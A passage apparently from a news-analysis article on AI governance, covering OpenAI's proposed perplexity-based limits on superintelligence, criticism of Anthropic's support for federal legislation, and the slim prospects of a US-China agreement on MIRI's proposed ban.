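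Companies have moved further than governments. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future.

OpenAI proposes thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who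 would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Companies may also fail to support a law despite their public statements. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised Amodei's essay but noted that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now promises to make a stronger law one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose one in practice.

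Support for some kind of restraint is much greater than it was in 2025, but there is little sign of the agreement between Washington and Beijing that a ban would need. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders may change their minds quickly and will then need a text ready to negotiate. A major accident could change their minds, though perhaps too late for MIRI's proposed limits to be enough.
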